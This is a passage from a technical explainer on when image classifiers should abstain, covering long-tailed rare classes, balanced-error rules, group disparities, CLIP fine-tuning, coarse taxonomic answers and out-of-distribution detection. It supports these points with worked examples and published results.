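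A further experiment by Rabanser and Papernot suggests that features hold more information on harder tasks. They trained a small additional network to predict, from the features of a ResNet-18, whether each answer would be wrong. They compared its predictions with the error probability implied by the softmax (one minus the top probability). On CIFAR-10 the additional network gained hardly any advantage during training, which agrees with *ShiftGuard*. Its advantage grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and even more on StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car. With an ensemble the advantage stayed small throughout.

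Rabanser and Papernot interpret the advantage as a sign of bad ranking. It could also come from correcting the scale of the probabilities, since they measure the advantage by squared error, which is higher for overconfident probabilities even when the ranking is perfect. But the advantage remained after temperature scaling, so scale probably doesn't fully explain it. If so, there is little reason to look inside the network with ten easy classes, and more reason with a hundred or more similar ones. The additional network also learns which directions in feature space are associated with errors, whereas a plain distance weights all directions equally.

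### What to do after abstaining

The information needed to classify an ambiguous picture usually isn't in the training set, and it may not be in the picture either. A zoologist who sees only the same dusk photograph is in much the same position as the classifier, so referring the image to a person helps most when that person knows something more, such as which neighbours keep a reddish dog. Otherwise, a photograph taken from closer up is likely to help more than another person's opinion.

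Rabanser and Papernot recommend collecting several labels per image to estimate how much of the error is irreducible. This is also a practical way to distinguish ambiguous images from unusual images of known classes. An image is ambiguous if five annotators split three to two on it. If all five immediately say "cat" but the classifier confidently said "dog", the fault is in the model or its training data.

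A person can identify an outlier, such as a hairless cat, from the image alone. But sending every hairless cat to a person indefinitely wastes their time, because the classifier could learn to recognize them. The better long-term response is to add images of breeds, poses and angles that the training set lacks, since another thousand ordinary cats would add very little. The images on which the system abstained are a good place to start looking, provided outliers score low enough to trigger abstention.

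Where new photographs are hard to get, Rabanser and Papernot suggest transfer learning, or altering existing images to add variety. They warn that transfer learning has sometimes made abstention worse, and that strong alterations can hurt it for minority classes. Mixup is one of the alterations they list, but Cattelan and Silva suspect it is one of the causes of broken confidence scores. Anyone who adds mixup to help with unusual images should redraw the risk-coverage curve afterwards, even if accuracy has gone up.

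## Rare classes in a long-tailed version of ImageNet

Rare classes cause errors even on clear, typical pictures. The garden camera's classifier may fail on an ordinary badger because it was trained on only a dozen badgers.

Researchers often study this problem on ImageNet-LT, a smaller version of ImageNet whose 1,000 classes are deliberately unequal in size. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* that it has 115,800 training images, with 1,280 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest.

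Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, used ImageNet-LT to ask how a classifier should abstain when errors on rare classes matter as much as errors on common ones. They trained a ResNet-50 and counted every class with 20 or fewer training images as a tail class and the rest as head classes. Tail classes supply about 2% of the images. ImageNet's own test set has 50 images of every class, so they reweighted it to the proportions of the training set, which makes tail images as scarce in testing as in training. (Their appendix lists 1,281,167 training images, but that is the size of the full ImageNet and probably a slip.)

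With this classifier, Chow's rule worked much better for head classes than for tail classes.

### How abstention can fail the tail

An invented test set of 1,000 images shows how this happens. The system abstains on the 100 images with the lowest top probability.

| | Head | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors without abstention | 48 (5.1%) | 30 (60%) | 78 (7.8%) |
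| Images answered after abstention | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Errors among them | 18 (2.0%) | 10 (50%) | 28 (3.1%) |

The classifier's overall error on the images it answers falls from 7.8% to 3.1%, but its tail error falls only from 60% to 50%. It gives no answer for 60% of the tail images, compared with 7% of the head images. It originally labelled 20 tail images correctly and now labels only 10 correctly, so someone who put up the camera to look for badgers has lost half of the correct sightings.

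The classifier may have low confidence in tail images even when it is right, so the threshold rejects correct answers. It may also confidently mistake a rare animal for a common one, as when the garden classifier labelled a badger a cat with a score of 0.94, and then the threshold accepts the error.

### Balanced error

Balanced error gives the head and the tail equal weight by averaging their error rates. When the classifier can abstain, Narasimhan and colleagues calculate each rate only on the images that get an answer:

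$$\text{balanced error} = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{answered, head}) + P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{answered, tail})\big].$$

In the example it falls from 32.5% to 26.0%. Worst-group error, a stricter measure, is the higher of the two rates, so it falls from 60% to 50%. Both measures also work with more than two groups. If each class is its own group, every class counts equally, whereas with only two groups a tail class with 20 training images still counts for more than one with 5.

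Without abstention, balanced error is easy to handle because each mistake has a fixed weight. The example has 19 times as many head images as tail images, so one tail error adds as much to the balanced error as 19 head errors. Once the system abstains, the weights depend on which images it rejects. It now answers 880 head images and 20 tail images, so one tail error counts as much as 44 head errors. Rejecting more tail images would raise this ratio further. The abstention rule should be based on these weights but also changes them, so nobody can fix them in advance.

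Under this definition, a system can also lower its balanced error by rejecting nearly all tail images. Suppose the system rejected 19 of its 20 remaining tail images and got the last one right. Tail error would drop from 50% to zero, which would lower balanced error by 0.25. At an abstention penalty of $c = 0.1$ per image, the 19 extra abstentions would add only 0.0019 to the average loss. The theory requires the system to answer only some nonzero share of each group. The paper's plots show head and tail error but not how many tail images each rule answers, and a user would need both.

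### The best rule for balanced error

For each group, let $\alpha$ be the number of groups times the share of all images that are in the group and that the classifier answers. In the example, $\alpha$ is $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$ for the head and $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$ for the tail. Each error in a group then has weight $1/\alpha$, which is 0.57 for a head image and 25 for a tail image.

Write $[k]$ for the group that contains class $k$, and $p_k$ for the true probability of that class. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best answer is the class with the highest reweighted probability $p_k/\alpha_{[k]}$, and that the system should abstain when

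$$\max_k \frac{p_k}{\alpha_{[k]}} \;<\; \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{[j]}} - \mu_{[j]}\right) p_j \; - \; c.$$

In words, the system abstains when the top reweighted probability is below a threshold that varies from image to image.

Chow's reasoning about expected loss still explains most of this. The sum of $p_j/\alpha_{[j]}$ over all classes is the expected loss if every possible answer were wrong. Choosing class $k$ subtracts $p_k/\alpha_{[k]}$ from this sum, leaving the expected loss of answering, which replaces $1-p_{\max}$ in Chow's rule. The sum is larger for an image that may show a rare animal, so the threshold is higher too. If all classes form a single group, the sum is the same for every image and the rule is again a fixed threshold on the top probability.

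The correction $\mu$ accounts for how each additional answer enlarges its group and dilutes the errors already there. Working out the effect of one more answer shows that, at the optimum, $\mu$ equals the group's current error rate divided by $\alpha$. In the example, this is 12.5 for the tail and about 0.01 for the head.

The table below applies both rules to three images at $c = 0.05$, with badgers as the only tail class.

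| True probabilities | Chow's rule | Rule for balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| cat 0.90, dog 0.10 | abstain | "cat" |
| cat 0.99, badger 0.01 | "cat" | abstain |
| cat 0.90, badger 0.10 | abstain | "badger" |

For the second image, the reweighted probability of "cat" is 0.563, below the threshold of 0.626. A 1% chance of a badger makes answering "cat" too risky, but a 10% chance of a dog does not, because cats and dogs are both common.

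The new rule answers "badger" for the third image, even though nine out of ten such images show cats, because it treats one tail error as equal to 44 head errors. Those weights were calculated from the images that Chow's rule answered. If the new rule answers more tail images, $\alpha$ for the tail rises and the weight of each tail error falls, so the same image may get a different answer after the update.

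### The plug-in algorithm

Narasimhan and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm that needs no retraining. It uses the softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier in place of the true ones, which is why they call it a plug-in method.

1. Choose trial values for the corrections $\mu$ and starting values for $\alpha$.
2. Apply the rule to a set of held-out labelled images.
3. Count how many images in each group got an answer, and calculate new values of $\alpha$ from those counts.
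4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The experiments used ten rounds.
5. Do the same for other trial values of $\mu$, and keep the rule with the lowest balanced error on the held-out images.

With only two groups, the search is small. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, only the difference between the two values of $\mu$ has to be tuned, and a percentile of the scores then sets the threshold for the desired abstention rate. Narasimhan and colleagues tried three values of the difference. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, they also searched exhaustively over $\alpha$ and a finer grid of $\mu$. The exhaustive search lowered the area under the balanced-error curve on test images from 0.291 to 0.284, a difference within the margin of error.

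Another version of the algorithm targets worst-group error. It runs the steps above, raises the weight of the group with the higher error, and repeats. The experiments use 25 rounds.

The rule's weak point is probably its reliance on softmax probabilities. It multiplies the small probabilities of rare classes by large weights, so it matters whether the classifier gives "badger" 0.01 or 0.03, and the classifier's probabilities are least reliable for these classes.

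### Why a rebalanced loss gives a different rule

A more familiar approach is to change the training. Logit adjustment, for example, adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its logit during training, so the network has to produce larger logits for rare classes to compensate. The added term is dropped after training. The resulting probabilities favour rare classes, and the user can then apply Chow's rule to them.

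Narasimhan and colleagues show that this combination abstains when

$$\max_k \frac{p_k}{\pi_{[k]}} \;<\; (1-c)\sum_j \frac{p_j}{\pi_{[j]}},$$

where $\pi$ is a group's share of all images, whether or not they get an answer. The weights therefore stay at the original 19 to 1 and never adjust to what the system rejects.

The rebalanced loss also multiplies $c$ by the sum, so the penalty for abstaining is higher on an image that probably shows a rare class. With the example's proportions, the penalty is about $1.05c$ for an image that certainly shows a cat and $20c$ for one that certainly shows a badger. Under the balanced-error rule, the penalty is $c$ for every abstention. The rebalanced loss is therefore not optimal for the objective that Narasimhan and colleagues chose, although a higher penalty for abstaining on badgers might suit someone who is looking for them.

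Chow's rule with rebalanced probabilities abstains on all three images in the previous table. It abstains on the image with a 1% chance of a badger because the rebalanced probability of "cat" is only 0.84. But it still abstains on the cat-or-dog image, as ordinary Chow's rule does.

### Results on three datasets

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the methods on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of more than 8,000 species in which some species naturally appear more often than others. Each cell below gives the area under the balanced-error curve, then the area under the worst-group-error curve, both averaged over five runs. Lower is better. Group-robust training minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

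| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 / 0.883 | 0.409 / 0.685 | 0.131 / 0.162 |
| Chow's rule, rebalanced loss | 0.359 / 0.570 | 0.213 / 0.274 | 0.111 / 0.114 |
| Chow's rule, group-robust training | 0.325 / 0.333 | 0.197 / 0.211 | 0.110 / 0.117 |
| Plug-in for balanced error | 0.292 / 0.416 | 0.205 / 0.248 | 0.108 / 0.118 |
| Plug-in for worst-group error | 0.287 / 0.321 | 0.198 / 0.213 | 0.108 / 0.113 |

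On ImageNet-LT, the plug-in rule for balanced error reduces the area under the balanced-error curve from 0.409 with Chow's rule to 0.205. The paper plots separate errors for the head (common classes) and tail (rare classes) but doesn't report their areas. These can be estimated from its table by assuming that the tail is the worse group at every abstention rate. On that assumption, the tail's area falls from 0.685 to 0.248, while the head's rises from 0.133 to 0.162. Chow's rule still has the lowest ordinary error because common classes supply 98% of the images.

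Much of the gain probably comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. The plug-in rule changes which class the system names, and so does a rebalanced loss, which already lowers the ImageNet area to 0.213. The theoretical flaw in combining that loss with Chow's rule therefore matters little on ImageNet, though it matters more on CIFAR-100 (0.359 against 0.292). Group-robust training does about as well as the plug-in rules on ImageNet. The main practical advantage of the plug-in rules is that they work with an already trained classifier.

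The methods' results are all much closer together on iNaturalist, where tail classes make up 12% of the images and Chow's rule has a much smaller gap between the groups.

Training the classifier and its abstention option together with one loss function gave a slightly lower balanced area than Chow's rule on CIFAR-100 (0.483 against 0.509), but a higher one on ImageNet (0.526 against 0.409) and iNaturalist (0.200 against 0.131). The ImageNet comparison is uncertain because the jointly trained models never abstained on more than 40% of the images at any setting of the cost.

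### When abstention widens a gap

Abstention can fail groups within a class as well as rare classes. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the label. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

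As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group fell on CelebA, a set of face photographs where the task was to identify hair colour and the misleading cue was gender. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. It rose steadily only on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, but the gap between groups still grew. Reducing coverage to 50% on MultiNLI raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

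Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same numbers of correct and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. In the 1,000-image example, abstention keeps 872 of 922 correct answers and 28 of 78 errors. If the system kept these proportions in both groups, it would keep about 19 correct answers and 11 errors on the tail, an error rate of 36% instead of 50%. The real classifiers also did substantially worse than this reference on their worst groups.

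To explain why, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the confidence score if the answer is correct and the negative of that score if it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, the system is correct on images with a margin of at least $\tau$, wrong on those with a margin of at most $-\tau$, and abstains on the rest. A distribution is "left-log-concave" if the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave below the mean, as it is for the normal distribution. Jones and colleagues prove that when the margin distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, a higher threshold raises accuracy if accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and lowers it otherwise.

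With a normal distribution of standard deviation 1 and mean 0.5, accuracy is 69% without abstention and 82% at a threshold of 1. With a mean of −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18% at the same threshold. The confident answers in such a group are mostly wrong, so removing the less confident ones lowers accuracy.

Accuracy below 50% on rare classes is a warning sign, but it doesn't determine whether abstention will help. In the 1,000-image example, tail accuracy starts at 40% and still rises to 50%, so its margins cannot meet the theorem's conditions. With a thousand classes, 40% accuracy is far better than guessing, and many of the wrong answers may have low confidence. Starting above 50% doesn't guarantee improvement either. The worst groups in the X-rays and in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, started above 50%, but their margins were skewed towards confident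 errors, and abstention eventually lowered their accuracy.

Matching the group-agnostic reference is harder still. Suppose the worst group has an error rate of 40% and the other groups 5%. Jones and colleagues show that barely confident answers must then be at least eight times as common in the worst group as in the others. Otherwise, abstention removes too many errors from the groups that were already accurate.

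To close the gap before the system starts to abstain, they train with group distributionally robust optimization (the group-robust training in the table above). With this training, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, roughly in step with the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method requires the group of each training image, and a hospital may have no record of which patients had a chest tube. This requirement is easy to meet for rare classes, because the class label gives the group.

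### Transfer learning for rare classes

Transfer learning can close much more of the gap, because it starts from a general model that may already have been trained on many pictures of badgers. Shi and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a new image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a badger".

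The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-LT, and every row uses the same type of network. Head classes here have more than 100 training images, and tail classes have fewer than 20. The overall figure also includes the classes in between.

| Training | Overall | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 60.9 | 73.6 | 41.0 |
| CLIP without further training | 68.3 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| CLIP, new final layer only | 74.4 | 77.6 | 68.0 |
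| CLIP, all weights retrained | 74.4 | 82.2 | 53.8 |
| CLIP, light fine-tuning | 78.3 | 81.3 | 73.4 |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on the new task. Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights gives the best accuracy on head classes, but it lowers accuracy on tail classes by about 14 percentage points compared with leaving CLIP unchanged. Tail accuracy fell even though Shi and colleagues used logit adjustment to protect rare classes.

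They trace the loss to a mismatch between training and test images. Retraining everything separates the classes well but distorts the distances between images of the same rare class in the network's feature space. A new badger image then no longer falls near the few training badgers, and the classifier underestimates the chance that it shows a badger. Logit adjustment can't fix this, because it corrects for how common a class is and assumes that the class's training and test images have similar features.

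Light fine-tuning freezes almost all of CLIP and trains a small number of weights. The best version trains small modules added to the frozen network. The choice of weights matters less than their number, since training an arbitrary small set of them still gave 72.2% accuracy on the rare classes. The full method, LIFT, trained 0.62 million weights for 10 passes through the data, compared with 85.8 million weights and 100 passes for the network trained from scratch.

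A pretrained model is not enough by itself to classify rare classes well. When Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary final layer on CLIP's features with the usual loss, tail accuracy was only 13.8%, far below CLIP's accuracy without further training. Light fine-tuning raised it to 33.7%, and adding logit adjustment raised it to 61.7%. Starting the final layer from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes brought it to 71.5%, and averaging predictions over slightly altered copies of each image added the last two points.

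Later work repeats the warning about heavy fine-tuning, but only *LIFT+* (2025), a follow-up to LIFT, adds measurements of the damage. It found that retraining all the weights lowered accuracy on the rare classes enough to make overall accuracy worse than retraining only the final layer. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) cites the earlier finding that logit adjustment alone is insufficient when training starts from CLIP. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still includes LIFT among the recent methods it compares against. The warning therefore has less independent support than the number of papers suggests.

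How much transfer learning helps depends on whether the class was also rare in the original training data. ImageNet-LT makes classes rare by removing pictures of things that are often common on the web, so CLIP does better on it than it would on classes that are rare there too. On iNaturalist, CLIP recognizes broad categories such as phylum well but does poorly on species without further training. LIFT reached 82.2% on iNaturalist's tail, compared with 74.8% for the same type of network trained from scratch, a gain of about 7 points compared with 32 on ImageNet-LT. *SciLT* (2026) also reports large gains on ImageNet-LT, especially for tail classes, but only marginal ones on iNaturalist, and attributes the difference to iNaturalist's finer distinctions. Transfer learning may also help less with scientific images that look little like web photographs.

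These experiments measured accuracy without abstention, so they don't show how well the improved classifiers choose when to abstain. But the improved classifiers start with higher accuracy, which Jones and colleagues found to be very important. A classifier that was right on 73% of the example's 50 tail images would label about 37 correctly, whereas the original one labelled 20 correctly before abstention and 10 after it. Where a suitable pretrained model exists, it seems better to use it first and then add abstention.

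### Coarser answers

A classifier that can't identify an animal's species may still be able to identify its family. *Solving Long-tailed Recognition with Deep Realistic Taxonomic Classifier* (Wu, Morgado and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea for rare classes. Its system, Deep-RTC, arranges the classes in a tree and can stop at any level where a finer answer would be too unreliable. Training on randomly cut versions of the tree teaches the system to answer at many levels of detail.

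Suppose a classifier gives a camera-trap image (a photograph that an animal triggers by walking past) a probability of 0.50 for badger, 0.30 for otter and 0.15 for weasel. No species is likely enough to name, but all three belong to the family Mustelidae, which therefore has a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that the loss is 1 for an error, 0.1 for an abstention and 0.03 for a correct family, since the family is less useful to know than the species. Answering "badger" has an expected loss of 0.50. Answering "Mustelidae" has an expected loss of $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.03 \approx 0.08$, which is also less than the loss from abstaining.

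Rare classes stand to gain most, because a family pools the training images of its members. A dozen images of badgers are too few for the network to learn from, but it can learn much of what the family has in common from thousands of images of otters and weasels. Wu and colleagues tested Deep-RTC on long-tailed versions of four datasets, including ImageNet and iNaturalist, and report that it beat earlier methods for long-tailed recognition and for abstention. They scored the methods by "correctly predicted bits", an information measure they proposed. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure, since a system could get everything right by answering "animal" every time.

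SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for camera-trap images, can give answers coarser than species. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports that it was trained on more than 65 million images and identifies animals down to species "if possible". According to Google's documentation, a separate detector first finds the animals, and the classifier then chooses among more than 2,000 labels. These include species, broader groups such as "felidae" (the cat family) and "mammalia", and "blank" for pictures without an animal.

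A broader label doesn't fix every error. If the classifier confidently calls a badger a cat, it won't move up the tree to a broader label. Even if it did, the smallest group containing both animals is the order of carnivores, which is much less specific than the badger's family, Mustelidae. A very broad label may also be little use to an ecologist counting leopards. But "mammal" can be correct even for a species missing from the training labels, which is useful because a rare class and an unseen class can be hard to tell apart.

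SpeciesNet still needs local testing despite its size. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, note that small animals remain difficult for camera-trap classifiers, which are also less accurate outside the ecosystems they were trained on. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) cites a comparison on videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda, where an earlier version of that system, built for African forests, beat SpeciesNet's accuracy by 37.7%. SpeciesNet handles only photographs, so the testers had to adapt it to video, which may account for part of the difference.

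Coarse answers can also help with the shortage of training images. A biologist who needs more leopard pictures can search the images labelled "felidae" first, instead of the whole collection. Google Research says that labels verified by users of Wildlife Insights, the platform that runs SpeciesNet, can become training data for the classifier.

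## Objects from classes the classifier never learned

Most classifiers that never learned the class "goat" have no broader label, such as "mammal", to give an image of one, so their only good response is to abstain. It is hard to find a signal that separates images of unseen classes from odd or ambiguous images of known classes.

Researchers typically train a classifier on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and then test it on a mixture of ordinary test images and foreign images, whose classes are not among the training labels. The choice of foreign classes largely determines how hard the test is. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses an existing distinction between far-OOD classes, which have little in common with the training classes, and near-OOD classes, which resemble them. For the garden camera, a goat is near-OOD and a football on the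 lawn is far-OOD. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, street photographs of house numbers are far-OOD, while the cats, dogs and trucks of CIFAR-10 are near-OOD because CIFAR-100 contains other mammals and vehicles. Before this paper, the best AUROC was close to 99% on the house numbers but about 85% on CIFAR-10.

### Why an unseen class can look certain

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class, accounting for correlations between features. The AUROC for separating dogs from the known classes was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, such as fur, so it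 doesn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs.

Confidence scores have the same problem, since the network computes its logits from the same features. A low top probability also means that the classifier can't decide between known classes, as with the animal at dusk, rather than that the image belongs to a class it never learned. A classifier that never learned dogs can give one a high score for "cat" simply because the dog looks nothing like a truck.

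A better distance measure would help only up to a point. Li, Lu and colleagues took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to separate known images from foreign ones, using labelled examples of both. Real detectors don't have labelled examples of the foreign images they will meet, yet even with them the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder foreign sets. In a second experiment, they limited the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions depended on the foreign images. The directions that worked best for classes similar to ImageNet's made the distance worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist species.

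They conclude that using an ordinary classifier to detect foreign images is fundamentally flawed. That conclusion is too harsh when the goal is abstention, as Xia and Bouganis (2022) make clear in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. A selective classifier only has to separate its correct answers from everything else. If it never learned goats, it should abstain on a goat and also on a fox that it is about to call a dog, so it doesn't need to tell the two apart.

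### The density-ratio rule

Chow's rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining, and Narasimhan and colleagues extend this comparison to foreign images. Let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among images of known classes, and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ its probability among foreign images. The loss is $c_{\text{in}}$ for abstaining on an image of a known class, $c_{\text{out}}$ for answering on a foreign image, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ for misclassifying an image of a known class. It is zero for correct answers and for abstaining on foreign images.

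For a given image, answering adds

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-p_{\max})\,P_{\text{in}}(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$$

to the total loss, and abstaining adds $c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(x)$. The system should abstain when the first amount is larger. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule:

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-p_{\max}) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{in}}.$$

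The fraction is the density ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the image is as probable among foreign images as among known ones.

Suppose $c_{\text{in}}=0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$. An image with a top probability of 0.98 and a density ratio of 1 scores $0.5\times0.02+0.3\times1=0.31$, which is more than 0.2, so the system abstains. An image with a top probability of 0.75 and a ratio of 0.1 scores $0.5\times0.25+0.3\times0.1=0.155$, so the system answers. No fixed threshold on the top probability could make both decisions, since it would have to reject 0.98 and accept 0.75.

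The rule is still a confidence threshold, but the threshold varies by image. With these costs, the system abstains when the top probability is below $0.6+0.6r$, where $r$ is the density ratio. The threshold is 0.60 for an image that could not be from an unlearned class and 0.90 when $r$ is 0.5. When $r$ is above two thirds, the threshold exceeds 1, so the system always abstains.

Two older rules are special cases. If $c_{\text{out}}=0$, foreign images don't matter and the system abstains when $1-p_{\max}>c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$, which is Chow's rule. If $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$, misclassifying a known image carries no penalty, so the rule ignores the top probability and the system abstains when the density ratio is above $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. This is pure density rejection, the goal of detectors built only to find foreign images.

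The density ratio doesn't measure how common foreign images are, so the cost calculation has to account for that too. In Chow's terms, let every wrong answer cost 1, including any answer about a goat, and let every abstention cost 0.1. If half of all pictures show goats, the system should abstain on an image with a top probability of 0.98 once its ratio exceeds about 0.09. If one picture in a hundred shows a goat, the limit is 8.8. The right decision for the same image can therefore differ between gardens.

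Narasimhan and colleagues ask users for two numbers instead of these penalties: the relative penalty for answering on an image from a class the classifier never learned, and the share of images on which the system may abstain. They then adjust a single parameter until the abstention rate matches that share.

### Estimating the density ratio

The true density ratio is unknown, and without foreign images to learn from, the user has to guess it. The plug-in method of Narasimhan and colleagues takes an existing score that tends to be higher for known images and treats it as an estimate of $P_{\text{in}}/P_{\text{out}}$, the inverse of the ratio. They tried two such scores. The L1 score is the sum of the absolute values of an image's features. The residual score measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training images' features. Neither score is a probability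 ratio. The method needs no retraining, but it has all the weaknesses of the score it uses.

A deployed system offers more to work with, because it collects unlabelled pictures that include some foreign ones. Say a share $\pi$ of these pictures shows known classes. The mixture then satisfies

$$\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

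The method uses this equation in three steps.

1. Train the classifier with an extra output that learns to tell training images from mixture images. This output gives an estimate of the left-hand side.
2. Average that estimate over images that could not be foreign. The last term is zero for them, so the average is an estimate of $\pi$.
3. Solve the equation for the density ratio of each new image.

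When foreign images are scarce in the mixture, small errors in step 1 cause large errors in the estimated density ratio. With $\pi=0.9$, the left-hand side is 0.91 for an image with a density ratio of 0.1 and 1.00 for an image with a density ratio of 1. An error of 0.05 in step 1 then shifts the estimated density ratio by 0.5. With $\pi=0.1$, the two values are 0.19 and 1.00, and the same error shifts the estimate by less than 0.06.

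The second step can also go wrong. In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues used a random 5% of the ordinary test images as the ones that could not be foreign. This works if foreign images never look like known ones, but images from near-OOD classes sometimes do, which makes the estimate of $\pi$ too high.

### The multiplicative alternative, SIRC

Xia and Bouganis had already combined a confidence score with a second score in a method called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). They wanted to avoid a side effect of existing detectors that is easy to see with the energy score. This score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The cat and the goat from the garden camera both have a softmax score of 0.88, but their energy scores are 4.13 and 1.13.

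Energy separated images of unknown classes from images of known classes better than the top softmax probability did, because it gave the classifier's errors on known classes scores closer to those of its correct answers. This improves results on a detection test, which counts every image of a known class as good, even if the classifier gets it wrong. But it makes selective classification worse, because the classifier should abstain on those errors too.

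With the top probability as the first score, SIRC measures doubt as a product:

$$(1-p_{\max})\left(1+e^{-(s-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a=\mu-3\sigma.$$

Here $s$ is the second score, such as the residual score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on known images. For a typical known image the second factor is about 1.05, so SIRC ranks ordinary images almost exactly as the softmax does. The factor is 2 when $s$ is three standard deviations below the mean and 21 when it is six below.

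Suppose an image has a top probability of 0.98 but a second score six standard deviations below the mean. SIRC gives it a doubt of 0.42, compared with 0.26 for a typical image with a top probability of 0.75, so the system would abstain on the 0.98 image first. If its top probability were 0.9999, though, its doubt would be only 0.002, less than that of a typical image at 0.98. The density-ratio rule adds the two kinds of doubt instead of multiplying them, so an image with a top probability of exactly 1 and a density ratio of 1 still scores 0.3 in the worked example, which is enough for abstention. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the best rule doesn't have SIRC's form, so SIRC can be suboptimal even when both of its scores are good.

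A practical advantage of the product, however, is that a useless second score does little harm. Xia and Bouganis tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating correct answers from four kinds of input that the system should reject. The near-OOD images come from ImageNet classes that are similar to the 200 but not among them.

| Score | Wrong answers | Near-OOD classes | iNaturalist species | Random noise |
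|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 90.4 | 85.6 | 94.2 | 89.3 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Residual score alone | 47.6 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 91.3 |
| SIRC (softmax and residual) | at least 90.2 | 85.5 | 94.1 | 98.2 |

The residual score is worse than guessing on three of the four kinds, yet SIRC loses almost nothing on those three and gains nine points on random noise. For near-OOD classes, combining the top probability with a second score made no noticeable difference for any of the second scores tested.

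### Tests of the density-ratio rule

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their rule on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56. Half of the test images were foreign, and the penalty for classifying one instead of abstaining was three times the penalty for misclassifying a known image. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. For the last row, the training data included an unlabelled mixture in which 10% of the images came from the same source as the foreign test images.

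| Method | House numbers | Places | Textures | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.344 | 0.342 |
| SIRC, residual score | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.341 |
| Plug-in rule, residual score | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.264 | 0.342 |
| Plug-in rule, unlabelled mixture | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.218 | 0.225 |

The plug-in rule with the residual score clearly beats SIRC on house numbers and textures, hardly differs from it on places, and gains nothing on OpenImages, a varied collection of web photographs. The unlabelled mixture does slightly worse than the residual score on house numbers but better on the other three sets, especially places and OpenImages. If a system regularly receives pictures of the same foreign objects, its unlabelled pictures are therefore worth keeping.

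Whether the mixture helps depends on its source. In another test, where 90% of the mixture came from OpenImages, the area fell to 0.182 on places but was 0.315 on house numbers, slightly worse than with the plain softmax score. Learning to recognize one kind of foreign image didn't help the network recognize the other.

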